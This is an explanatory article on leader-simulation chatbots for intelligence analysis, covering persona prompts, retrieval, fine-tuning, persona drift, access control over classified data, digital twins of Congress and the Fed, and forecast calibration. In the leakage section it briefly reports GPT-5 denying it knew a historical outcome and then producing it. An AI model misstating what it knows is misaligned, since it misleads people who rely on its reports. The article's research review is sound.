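Suppose Ana Verin is president of Orvia, an invented country that shares a river with a larger neighbour. An analyst asks a chatbot that simulates her, "Will you sign the river treaty this year?" Verin has publicly sworn never to sign under threat. Last week she dismissed her water minister, the treaty's main opponent in the cabinet. According to a secret report, she has told her finance minister that she will sign in December, after an election.

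### Persona prompts

Verin's persona prompt might read: "You are Ana Verin, 58, president of Orvia and a former hydraulic engineer. You distrust your neighbour, hate to look weak and face an election in November." The prompt does not change the model's parameters.

With this prompt, the chatbot will probably refuse to sign, because text about a proud nationalist before an election usually continues that way. The prompt omits the minister's dismissal and the private promise. Somebody could add both in a minute, which makes this method the easiest to update. But the model fills every remaining gap by inventing details or by drawing on its training data, which ends months or years before the conversation. If the analyst asks which ministers support the treaty, the chatbot may name someone who has left office or never existed.

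Even a short description of a politician can help a model answer as them. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) gave four models the name, age, birthplace, country and party affiliations of each of 710 members, along with speeches from the relevant debates, and asked how each member would vote on 47 proposals. The best model, Llama 3 70B, scored a weighted F1 of 0.793. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and, for each kind of vote, penalises both failing to predict it and predicting it wrongly. Always guessing "in favour", the most common vote, would score 0.666. Longer descriptions from Wikipedia sometimes helped the smaller models, but the larger ones did slightly better with the short description.

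Without a persona, Llama 3 70B voted for 43 of the 47 proposals, a record closest to those of the centre-left and liberal groups. With personas, it predicted the votes of those groups and the Greens best and those of the far-left and far-right groups worst. It also almost never predicted an abstention. A leader chatbot with the same weaknesses would be least reliable for the leaders who differ most from the model's default, who probably include most of those the CIA worries about. It might also fail to predict that a president would stall, a common way of dealing with a treaty.

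### Retrieval

Retrieval starts with a store of documents. A program splits them into passages, often of a few hundred words, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Developers train embedding models so that passages on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. When the analyst asks a question, the system turns it into a vector too, ranks the passages by similarity, and adds the best few to the prompt. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

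similarity(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) ÷ (|*q*| × |*d*|)

Here *q* is the question's vector and *d* the passage's. The dot product *q* · *d* multiplies the numbers in the same position and adds the results, and |*q*| and |*d*| are the vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. In this example, the question about the treaty has the vector (4, 3).

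| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Verin's speech about never signing under threat | (3, 4) | (12 + 12) ÷ 25 = 0.96 |
| Secret report of her promise to sign in December | (5, 0) | (20 + 0) ÷ 25 = 0.80 |
| News of the water minister's dismissal | (0, 5) | (0 + 15) ÷ 25 = 0.60 |

If the system keeps the top two passages, the model receives the speech and the secret report, and Verin's chatbot may well answer, "Not before the election." The model doesn't receive the news item about the dismissal because it barely mentions the treaty, although an experienced analyst might consider the dismissal the best public clue. Similarity measures whether a passage is on the same subject, which is often a poor guide to its importance.

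A developer can add a new speech to the store in seconds, without any training. But old speeches stay in the store and can outrank newer ones unless the developer gives recent documents extra weight.

The slant of the supplied text can also change the answer. Kreutner and colleagues replaced the speeches in their prompts with machine-written ones that argued the opposite side. The proposals stayed the same, but Llama 3 70B without a persona voted for 32 of them instead of 43. A chatbot simulating a president would probably answer the same question more belligerently if it retrieved mostly speeches to party rallies than if it retrieved minutes of trade talks.

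### Fine-tuning

To fine-tune a model on Verin, a developer would collect her speeches and interviews and turn them into examples, such as an interviewer's question followed by her reply. Training then adjusts the parameters to make her actual words more probable. The developer needs a lot of text, suitable hardware and a round of testing, and has to repeat the work when Verin changes her position or the supplier releases a better base model. But Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a paper from Microsoft, that fine-tuning embeds specialist knowledge more effectively than retrieval does. It can also shorten the prompt, which makes each answer cheaper.

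Verin's fine-tuned chatbot would be the most convincing of the three. It might compare diplomacy to dam-building, as she does, and use her favourite proverb. It would also probably answer that she will never sign, since she has said so in public for years and her speeches contain no trace of the December plan. Speeches give a model thousands of examples of how politicians talk but very few of how they weigh trade-offs in private, so the chatbot can imitate Verin's style well while capturing little of her judgement.

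Models can miss tactics for the same reason. *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026) compared a language model's placement of Swiss members of parliament on a left-right scale with their voting records. The model generally placed the Greens further left than their votes did. The Greens had often voted towards the centre to strengthen their alliances. The model apparently reflected the party's positions, but not the compromises it made to get results. Foreign leaders often make such compromises, and analysts want to know about them in advance.

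### Drift out of character in long conversations

A persona prompt comes at the start of a conversation, so it makes up a smaller share of the model's input with each exchange, and the chatbot may slip out of character. Researchers call this persona drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that the experiment used LLaMA-2-70B talking to itself. That model is old by current standards.

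*SPASM* (2026) describes a simple way to measure drift. A researcher puts the same questions to the character before the conversation starts and again after *t* turns, converts both answers into vectors, and calculates:

drift(*t*) = 1 − similarity(answer before, answer at turn *t*)

A score of 0 means the two answers' vectors point the same way. An analyst could ask the simulated Verin what she wants from her neighbour at the start and again after 20 exchanges, and compare the answers. One weakness is that the score also rises if the analyst has told Verin something that would make the real president reconsider.

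Newer models still drift, some much more than others. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from ten organisations on records of long coding sessions, including one of more than 9,600 steps. Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Condensing the earlier conversation did not reliably restore the original character, but a reminder of the role helped every model. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), by contrast, three open models stayed stable while coding and drifted most in conversations about philosophy and therapy. The sessions in *ContextEcho* were far longer, which may explain part of the difference. An analyst's conversation with a simulated president about fear, pride and history would resemble the therapy conversations more than the coding sessions.

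Those two studies measured how a chatbot loses its normal helpful-assistant character. A leader chatbot plays an assigned character, so it is more likely to drift back towards the assistant. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) found that as a conversation grew, replies increasingly reverted to the base model's general habits, overriding the backstory from the first turn. After an hour of questions, Verin might start to acknowledge both sides' concerns and recommend dialogue. An analyst could mistake this for evidence that the right arguments would persuade her. As simple remedies, the system can repeat the persona prompt before each question, or the analyst can start a new conversation.

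### Why classified material complicates the choice

Intelligence agencies divide their secrets into compartments, and officers see only the secrets they need for their work. A retrieval system can preserve these divisions by checking who is asking, searching only the documents that person may read, and passing the results to a model with no secrets in its parameters. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes companies that build such systems for the US government. In one example, an analyst who covers Iraq can ask about American warships in the Persian Gulf and get an answer drawn from secret reports. If she asks about Chinese military technology, the system finds nothing, because her library has no secret documents on China.

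With this protection, a simulated leader can give contradictory answers to analysts with different clearances. An analyst with clearance for the report on Verin's promise would hear that she will sign after the election, while a colleague without it would hear that she will never sign under threat. If they compared notes, they might attribute the difference to chance. The CIA's tool would have this problem too if it combines retrieval with clearance checks, but that is an inference, since the agency has not described its design.

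Retrieval also shows its sources, so the analyst can open the secret report and judge whether it supports the reply. But a list of sources won't show whether the persona prompt or the training data influenced the reply more than the report did.

Fine-tuning allows neither kind of control, because a model's knowledge is entangled across its whole network, as *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, told German that if an agency trained a shared model on all its files, "compartmentalization goes out the window". Raymond has a product to sell, but his point holds regardless. Bhatt and colleagues note that a model can reveal a secret just by paraphrasing the original text.

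Bhatt and colleagues propose a strict rule that people may use a fine-tuned model only if they are allowed to read every document in its training set. Suppose ten analysts work on Orvia and the archive has 1,000 documents. All ten are allowed to read 700 of them, four are allowed to read 950, and one is allowed to read everything. The agency can train a model on 700 documents for ten people, on 950 for four, or on all 1,000 for one. Training a separate model for every person would avoid this trade-off, but Bhatt and colleagues consider that too expensive.

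As a compromise, developers can train a small add-on set of parameters, called an adapter, for each level of access and load only those a user is allowed to have. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes one such system and notes that someone has to maintain all the adapters. That work might be manageable for a chatbot of a single leader, because the analysts who cover one country probably share many clearances. But the most revealing reports, such as those from a source in the president's office, are restricted to the fewest readers.

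Retrieval can leak secrets too. *Permit* (2026) warns that rules attached to documents don't govern what a model infers from them, and that retrieval errors can let information through. A reply in a president's voice adds another risk because it has no classification markings of its own. If Verin's chatbot says "after the election" and the analyst repeats that in an unclassified email, the secret has leaked even though nobody copied a secret document.

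The Decoder reported that the Pentagon planned to let AI companies train models on classified data in secure data centres, after testing how the models performed with unclassified data. Until then, models could be used to read classified data but could not be trained on it.

The need to keep compartments separate makes it more likely that the CIA's tool uses a persona prompt with retrieval. So does the agency's plan to use several suppliers, because a document store is much easier to move to a new model than fine-tuning is. The agency could still fine-tune a model on a leader's public speeches, which contain no secrets, and retrieve the classified material separately. This is inference from comparable systems.

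### The digital twin of Congress

The best-documented attempt to build digital twins of politicians uses no secret material. In *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025) modelled members of the House and Senate from their posts on Twitter, now X. Chen and Helm had described an earlier design, which fine-tuned a model on each member's tweets, in a submission to the US government titled *Request for Information on the National Digital Twins R&D Strategic Plan*. The published system instead uses a persona prompt and retrieval, which is far easier to keep current for hundreds of people.

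The system uses Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. The persona prompt is "You are U.S. Congressperson" followed by a name, and for each request the system retrieves one of the member's old tweets as an example. Its database has more than three million posts and reposts from over 1,171 members of Congress. Some of the posts date from 2011, and the database grows every day.

Helm and colleagues first tested whether the generated tweets could pass for real ones. For each of 100 members, they gave the model the opening words of 100 real tweets from after January 2023 to complete. The retrieved examples all came from before that date. They then used a simple statistical classifier to try to separate the completions from 100 other real tweets by the same member. They converted its accuracy into a score, τ = accuracy ÷ 0.5 − 1, which is 0 if the classifier does no better than a coin toss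 and 1 if it is always right. For comparison, they also ran the classifier on two sets of real tweets by the same person, since even these differ somewhat by chance.

| Compared with a member's real tweets | Average τ | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a generic prompt | 0.57 | 78.5% |
| Model with the member's name | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| Model with the name and a retrieved tweet | 0.24 | 62% |
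| Other real tweets by the same member | 0.10 | 55% |

Retrieval made more difference than the name, but only 16 of the 100 simulated members did as well as their own real tweets. Sixty-three met a much easier standard, scoring below the highest result for any member when real tweets were compared with other real tweets. The abstract's description of the simulated tweets as "largely indistinguishable" from real ones is generous.

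The test also seems to have given the model a hint. The system retrieved the old tweet most similar to the one being completed, and the examples suggest that it searched with the full text, not just the opening. In one tweet, Representative Henry Cuellar of Texas announced a $3 million grant for the Gateway Community Health Center. From the opening "Today, I am pleased", the model with retrieval named the right clinic, which it could hardly have guessed from those words, but gave the wrong sum, $1.5 million. An analyst trying to predict a leader's statement couldn't provide such a hint, because the full text wouldn't be available yet.

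Helm and colleagues removed replies in which the model refused to write a tweet, for instance because the content might defame somebody. The median number of refusals was zero, but in the worst case they removed 95 of 100 replies. Commercial chatbots have similar safeguards, and if these kept a simulated dictator from making threats, the simulation would mislead an analyst unless the refusal was obvious.

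Helm and colleagues judged the system against a definition from the US National Academies, which they divide into four requirements: the data must be current, the model must follow its original, the predictions must be useful, and the results must be able to affect the original. In 2025 they wrote that their model "satisfies" the definition. Helm, Chen and colleagues (2026) revised the paper for a computational linguistics conference and wrote in the abstract that the model "moves towards satisfying" the definition, but in the conclusion they still wrote that it "reasonably satisfies" it. The more cautious wording is better, because for the fourth requirement they argue only that lobbyists could use the predictions to decide which senators to approach, and don't report that any lobbyist has.

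### Predicting votes, and the party-line baseline

For each bill, Helm and colleagues had ChatGPT write 20 questions, such as whether the member supports the proposed pandemic relief. Each simulated member answered every question 20 times in the form of a tweet. The system turned the answers into vectors, averaged the repeats, and placed all the members on a map where those with similar answers were close together. It predicted a member's vote from how the nearest members on the map had voted on the same bill, rather than by asking the simulated member directly.

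The median accuracy on 13 bills was 87 percent. A map made from the retrieved tweets alone reached 62 percent, the same as guessing the most common vote for everyone, so the model added useful information. Much of that information may be party membership, since the prompt names the member and Llama 3's training data presumably included the party of most members of Congress. A baseline that assumes each member votes with the majority of his or her party had a median accuracy of 88 percent on the same bills.

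The comparison slightly favours the twin, because Helm and colleagues chose the best-performing number of neighbours for each bill, which they acknowledge usually inflates accuracy. They also point out that the twin did better than the baseline on bills where party was a poor guide. The clearest evidence comes from four bills for which they used House votes to predict later Senate votes. The twin was more accurate than the party line on the two bills where the party line was least accurate (74 percent against 69, and 70 against 65), and less accurate on the other two (94 against 100, and 73 against 82).

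The researchers also gave each senator a "flip score," which is higher the closer the senator is on the map to a House member of the same party who voted against the party. Across the four bills, the share of senators who voted against their party rose from roughly 10 percent at the lowest scores to about 30 percent at the highest. A lobbyist could use the scores to decide which senators to call first.

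This method would be hard to apply to a foreign president. It relies on how hundreds of colleagues have already voted on the same question, and a president deciding whether to sign a treaty has no such colleagues.

*Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2024), another simulation of Congress, comes closer to what a leader chatbot would have to do. It uses a profile of each of 432 House members, built from biographical facts, details of the district, bills the member had sponsored and 20 past votes. Before choosing a member's vote on a bill, the model considers what the member thinks is good policy, what the voters want and what party leaders want. The simulated leaders vote first, and the other members see those predicted votes before casting their own.

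Using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the base model, the system correctly predicted 92.1 percent of votes in the most recent fifth of the data. The best of the five older systems that Li and colleagues tested got 91.7 percent. In a separate test, hiding the names of members and bills lowered accuracy by only about one point, so the model was mostly using the profiles and not its memory of famous politicians. Supplying members' full voting records instead of 20 sampled votes made the predictions worse, and accuracy fell further as the records grew longer. If newer models have the same weakness, an agency could make a leader chatbot less accurate by giving it everything in the archive.

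None of the five comparison systems predicted that each politician would vote with their party, and the closest published figures suggest that this prediction would usually be right. According to Brookings' *Party Unity Scores in Congressional Voting, 1954-2022* (2024), on votes where most Democrats opposed most Republicans, House Democrats voted with their party 99 percent of the time in 2021 and 98 percent in 2022, and House Republicans did so 96 and 94 percent of the time.

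| System and test | Accuracy | Party-line accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Congress twin, 13 bills (median) | 87% | 88% |
| Congress twin, four Senate votes (average) | 78% | 79% |
| Political Actor Agent, latest fifth of its House votes | 92.1% | Not reported; 94–99% on votes that divided the parties in 2021 and 2022 |

The comparison does not show that the Political Actor Agent does worse than the party line. The agent's test included votes on which the parties agreed, and it had to predict abstentions. It also had to predict what the leaders would do, whereas the baseline starts from how the party actually voted. Its latest votes probably came from the Congress that began in 2023, when House Republicans were unusually divided. Roll Call's *House GOP had lowest win rate on 'party unity' votes since 1982* (2024) describes a series of votes to cut officials' salaries in which 45 to 75 Republicans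 joined the Democrats. Still, 92.1 percent is not evidence of insight into individual politicians until somebody runs the baseline on the same votes.

The result is similar in Europe. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models predicting votes in the European Parliament did worse than a rule that assumes each member votes with the majority of his or her political group. Votes may also be easier to predict than beliefs. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) notes that recorded votes can reflect party discipline instead of a member's underlying position, so a system can predict them well without modelling the person.

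Members who vote against their party are a better test of whether a simulation has captured an individual. Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026) found that, on votes that divided the parties in 2025, House Republicans voted with their party 95 percent of the time and Democrats 93 percent. Cuellar, whose grant the Congress twin got wrong, opposed his party on 35.9 percent of these votes, so assuming he always votes with his party would be right only 64 percent of the time. A simulation that predicted his votes with even 80 percent accuracy would give a lobbyist information that his party affiliation does not.

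## Whether simulated people answer and decide like the real ones

Researchers have run stricter tests than predicting votes in Congress by simulating ordinary people, whom they can interview for hours and question again later, and a few officials whose decisions are on record. In these tests, the simulations match people's attitudes fairly well but their choices much less well.

### A thousand interviewed Americans

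In the best-known test, described in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults. An AI first interviewed each of them by voice for about two hours on their lives and views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. They repeated these two weeks later, which showed how consistently people answer the same questions. A language model received each person's interview transcript and an instruction to imitate that person, then answered the same questions.

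Other researchers usually quote the result that the simulations were 85 percent accurate on the survey. That figure is the simulations' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, it doesn't mean that the simulations matched 85 percent of the answers. Simulations that used only demographic facts, such as age and party, reached about 70 percent on the same scale.

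Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Given each person's interview and other survey answers, the model matched 72.8 percent of their answers. The participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time, so the model did 92 percent as well as they did. Guessing the most common answer to every question, with no information about the person, matched 59.3 percent, or 75 percent on the same scale. The model therefore covered about two-thirds of the gap between that guess and the participants' own consistency.

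The model did not achieve that gain just by copying answers from the interviews. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview. They estimate that the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions were stated in the transcripts, and that answers could be inferred from them for about four in ten. For example, if a participant mentioned studying full-time, the model could infer that he or she probably had no supervisor at work. A leader chatbot could make similar inferences from a biography.

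The model did much worse on economic games, in which players decide how much money to share with a stranger or whether to cooperate with someone who might cheat them. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.29 when it had the interview and survey answers and 0.27 when it had only demographic facts. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28, and the participants' own choices differed by 0.21 from one session to the next. A two-hour interview and a long questionnaire did not help the model predict what people would do with money in these games. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

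### Tests on new questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues, mostly at Columbia University, ran a broader test with less favorable results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They took people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences, and gave all of each person's answers to a language model to create a "digital twin" of that person. They then put new questions to both the people and their twins in 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular news article or accept an algorithm's hiring decisions.

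Accuracy was one minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. The same model scored 0.734 with no information about the person, and random answers scored 0.629. With only 14 demographic facts, the model scored 0.746, which was not statistically different from the twins' score, so the other 500 or so answers added almost nothing.

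The twins were better at ranking people. Across participants, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones was 0.20, against 0.15 with demographics alone and 0.08 with no information. Peng and colleagues compare 0.20 to the correlation between height and intelligence. In their example of how ranking can improve when accuracy does not, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins that use only demographics might answer 3 for both, and the full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but the full twins put the two people in the right order. By analogy, an analyst might trust simulated leaders more to show which of two presidents is more hostile to a treaty than to predict whether either would sign it.

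Peng and colleagues also tried two better models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation in any version was 0.23. They then trained a separate conventional statistical model for each outcome, using up to 650 other people's answers to the same question, and the correlation still stayed below 0.29. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the data, since a person's answers to 500 questions may not contain enough information to predict their answer to the next one.

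The two studies differ on how much personal detail helps, probably because they used different kinds of questions. Park and colleagues mostly predicted survey attitudes from interviews and other survey answers on related subjects, whereas Peng and colleagues deliberately used unfamiliar material. A chatbot imitating a leader is therefore likely to do best on subjects the leader has discussed for years, and worse in a new kind of crisis.

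### Matching a group and matching one person

Simulations look far more accurate when researchers compare averages rather than individuals. *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which a language model's answers had a correlation of 0.95 with average human answers. Such a result is very little evidence that a model can predict any one person's answers, because individual errors can cancel out in an average.

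Suppose 60 of 100 voters support a treaty and 40 oppose it. A simulation that assigns 60 yes answers and 40 no answers at random reproduces the group perfectly. It would match a supporter 60 percent of the time and an opponent 40 percent of the time, so it would be right about

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent

of individual voters. A simulation that answers yes for everybody would be right about 60 percent of them but would wrongly show the whole group in favour. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) notes that the same conflict occurs in real systems, where matching the spread of a group's answers more closely can make individual answers less accurate. A pollster might reasonably choose the first simulation. An agency that wants to know what one president will do can't average away its mistakes about him, so good results from simulated opinion polls are weak evidence for leader chatbots.

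### Why simulated people are too alike and too typical

The twins' answers varied less than the real people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes that Peng and colleagues measured. Picking the most likely answer for each person reduces variation. If 100 people with the same description would split 70 to 30, their 100 simulated versions would all give the majority's answer. The model also starts from its own default answer, and information about a person moves it only part of the way toward that person's real answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers were on average 0.25 away from the real person's and 0.18 away from the answers the model gave without any information about the person.

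When the answers do move away from the default, they often move towards a stereotype. The twins' answers were closest, at 0.13, to those of simulations that used only demographics. Park and colleagues measured a related problem: simulated people's opinions fit together too neatly. A simulated conservative, for example, holds conservative views on more issues than real conservatives do. The average correlation between an attitude and the person's ideology was 0.26 among real participants, 0.57 in simulations based on demographics, and 0.38 in those that also used interviews and surveys.

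Leaders, too, sometimes act out of character, and these exceptions can decide the outcome of a negotiation. Menachem Begin, whom the CIA's analysts thought increasingly rigid, agreed at Camp David to return the whole of Sinai to Egypt. A simulation that exaggerated his rigidity would probably have refused. One that drifted towards the model's default behaviour could make the opposite mistake and give way on everything.

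Peng and colleagues also found that their twins were too well informed and too rational. On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to know it when the real people didn't. More detail does not seem to fix this. In the economic games, Park and colleagues found that simulations based on rich interviews were just as overly rational as those based on demographics alone. According to Jerrold Post, Saddam Hussein knew little of the world beyond the Arab countries. A simulated Saddam could easily understand American military power better than the real one did, and so make better decisions.

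Simulated people also overreact to changes in the question. Park and colleagues repeated five published experiments in which some participants see one version of a situation and the rest see another. The typical difference in responses between the two versions was 8.2 times as large among simulations based on demographics as among real people, and 4.9 times as large among those given interviews and surveys. If a simulated president becomes far more cooperative once an analyst mentions sanctions, the real effect of sanctions may be much smaller. The order of the five effects by size was roughly right in the simulations, but five experiments are too few to rely on.

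### From personality to decisions

A description of someone's character may leave out reasons for their choices. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tested this with 46 adults. Each spent about an hour typing answers to a language model's questions about their life and character, then responded to 25 dilemmas that set one value or obligation against another. GPT-5 tried to predict those responses from the interview transcripts.

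It scored 0.400 with the full interview and 0.392 with no information about the person. Giving everyone the majority's answer scored 0.407. The sample is small but large enough to make an improvement of more than about three percentage points unlikely.

Su and colleagues then had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, look for the cause. In 85 percent of the wrong predictions on multiple-choice questions, it found nothing in the transcript that pointed to the person's choice over the alternatives. The interviews did contain information about personality, but it didn't help with the dilemmas. With the transcripts, GPT-5's success at guessing a person's Myers-Briggs type, a popular personality classification, rose from 33 to 54 percent.

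| Test | No information about the person | Demographics only | Richest description | Person's own repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues: survey answers matched | 59.3% (most common answer) | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Park and colleagues: error in economic games (lower is better) | 0.28 (average choice) | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Peng and colleagues: accuracy on new questions | 0.734 | 0.746 | 0.748 | Not measured |
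| Su and colleagues: accuracy on dilemmas | 0.392 | Not tested | 0.400 | Not measured |

Leader profiles may have the same weakness, because much of a typical profile describes temperament and beliefs. Better profiles also record how the leader behaved in earlier negotiations. Su and colleagues cite other research in which a person's raw history predicted behaviour better than summaries did. An agency might therefore gain more by adding a leader's past decisions, including the options he rejected, than more about his childhood.

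### Simulating the Federal Reserve

Of the officials whose simulations researchers have checked against real decisions, interest-rate setters are probably the most like heads of government. The Federal Open Market Committee sets the main US interest rate at eight scheduled meetings a year, and its members explain their views at length in public. *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) simulated these meetings with language models playing the members. Hayden Helm, who led the work on the digital twin of Congress, has since tried a different method with Dassori, an investor. *A Persona-based Rate Action Index* (Helm and Dassori, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to simulate 17 of the 19 members from official biographies and 24,333 retrievable statements.

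Before each meeting, the researchers gave each simulated member the latest inflation, unemployment and interest rates and asked them 30 questions about monetary policy. They turned the answers into vectors and placed each member on a line from "dovish" (favouring lower rates) to "hawkish" (favouring higher ones). The average position formed an index, and a simple classifier used it to predict whether the committee would raise, hold or cut the rate. They tested these predictions on the 32 meetings from 2022 to 2025.

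| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Repeat the committee's previous decision | 25 of 32 (78%) |
| Index from all simulated members | 22 of 32 (69%) |
| Index from the simulated chair alone | 22 of 32 (69%) |
| Score the retrieved statements without generating answers | 18 of 32 (56%) |
| Ask each simulated member to vote | 17 of 32 (53%) |
| Always predict a hold | 15 of 32 (47%) |

The simulated chair alone did as well as the whole committee, which is mildly encouraging for simulating one leader. But predicting that the committee would repeat its last decision, which needs no AI, beat both. Helm and Dassori reply that this rule must fail whenever the committee changes course, which is when people most want a prediction. The objection is fair, but the index correctly predicted only two of the seven changes. Always predicting a hold would have correctly predicted three, because the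 committee switched to a hold in June 2023, September 2023 and January 2025.

The index also missed all six cuts. The committee held rates at its other ten meetings in 2024 and 2025, so an index that never predicts a cut could at best be as accurate as always predicting a hold. The two were equally accurate at the meetings after GPT-4o-mini's training data ended in late 2023.

It was better at showing where policy was heading. Its ups and downs most closely matched the level of the interest rate about eight meetings later. Members' public statements apparently revealed a change of outlook long before they acted on it, but not at which meeting they would act. Heads of government would probably be harder to predict, because they don't choose from three options on a published timetable and few explain in advance which data would change their minds.

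### Turning replies into a forecast

The simplest way to get a probability from a leader chatbot is to ask the same question many times. Suppose an analyst asks the simulated Ana Verin, the invented president of Orvia, whether she will sign the river treaty this year. The analyst starts a new conversation each time, and she refuses in 70 of 100 runs. If the runs are independent, the standard error of that share is

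√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.046

or about 4.6 percentage points. With an unlimited number of runs, the share of refusals would probably be between 61 and 79 percent. Running the model 10,000 times would cut the error to less than half a point.

All this precision concerns the model's replies. The share may differ from Verin's probability of refusing, and more runs will not bring it any closer. The share also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely words. If the reply depends on one choice between "yes" and "no", and the split is 70 to 30 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes it about 84 to 16, even though nothing about Verin has changed.

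The agency needs a record of earlier cases to turn the share of simulation runs that end in a given decision into a forecast. If leaders refused in only 55 percent of the cases where about 70 percent of runs ended in refusal, then 55 percent is the better forecast. Forecasters call this adjustment calibration.

The usual way to score a probability afterwards is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

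Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better.

| Forecast that Verin will refuse | Score if she refuses | Score if she signs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

A forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 every time. Saying 70 percent does better on average only if the event happens more than 60 percent of the time, since 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.49 is also 0.25. Confident mistakes worsen the score sharply, so a chatbot that gives the same flat refusal in 95 of 100 runs needs to be right almost every time. One decision can't show whether a forecaster is good, because even well-judged 70 percent forecasts should miss three times in ten.

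### When the outcome is already in the training data

Agencies would naturally want to test a leader chatbot on famous past decisions because they know how those turned out, but the model's training data may include the outcomes too. Any current model's training data includes a huge amount about Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, so if a simulated Putin chooses to invade, that isn't evidence that the chatbot can predict the real Putin's decisions.

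*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a simulated Fed committee was accurate on 15 of 16 meetings in 2023 and 2024, or 93.75 percent. Repeating the previous decision would have given the right direction at 12 of them. The score is evidence of skill only if the model's training data stopped before the meetings it covers, because a model trained on data from after 2024 could have learned how all of them ended.

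The model does not need to have memorised the outcome for a test to mislead. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat a contaminated forecast as a mixture:

forecast = (1 − *w*) × honest forecast + *w* × outcome

Here *w* is the share of the outcome that has leaked in, from 0 to 1. Suppose a model would have given an invasion a 30 percent chance without any leak, and the invasion happened. Its Brier score would be 0.49. If *w* is 0.5, the forecast rises to 65 percent and the score falls to about 0.12, which is three-quarters of the improvement a full leak would produce. By this formula, the distortion is greatest for events that surprised people at the time and received a lot of coverage afterwards. Many of the decisions an intelligence agency would choose for a test fit that description.

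Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not work reliably. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) describes a case where GPT-5 denied knowing a historical outcome and then produced the correct value. Retrieval causes further leaks. Filters that exclude later documents rely on date labels, which are often unreliable according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026). Even a correct date can let later information through if it marks when an event happened and the document was released afterward. The Fed publishes its meeting transcripts after five years, and when Helm and Dassori filed them by meeting date instead of release date, their index's accuracy rose from 69 to 75 percent.

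The choice of questions can also give away answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of asking whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can infer that she did not, because otherwise the tester would not yet know the answer.

A common check for leakage is to compare a model's scores on events before and after the end of its training data. Zhang and Stadie show that this doesn't work. They gave five leading models only questions whose outcomes came after their training data ended, so none could have leaked, and four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions. The models' knowledge was less out of date for those questions, which produces the same drop in scores over time as leakage. Likewise, the drop in the Fed index's performance after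 late 2023 does not prove that its earlier results were contaminated. The committee had also moved from raising rates, which the index detected well, to cutting them, and this could also explain the drop.

Zhang and Stadie propose corrections that use a known training cutoff or an uncontaminated model for comparison. It would be simpler to record a leader chatbot's answers before the real leader decides. This requires waiting for the decision, but it also tests the chatbot on the kind of question it is meant to answer.

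### Role-play or a direct question

An analyst could ask a language model directly, "What is the probability that Verin will sign this year?" instead of having it role-play him. There are reasonable arguments for both methods. Role-play should make the model consider the decision from the leader's point of view, including the leader's mistaken beliefs. A direct question lets the model use information that the leader doesn't have or wouldn't admit to, such as how often similar presidents have signed similar treaties. It also asks for a probability, which a simulated president is unlikely to offer.

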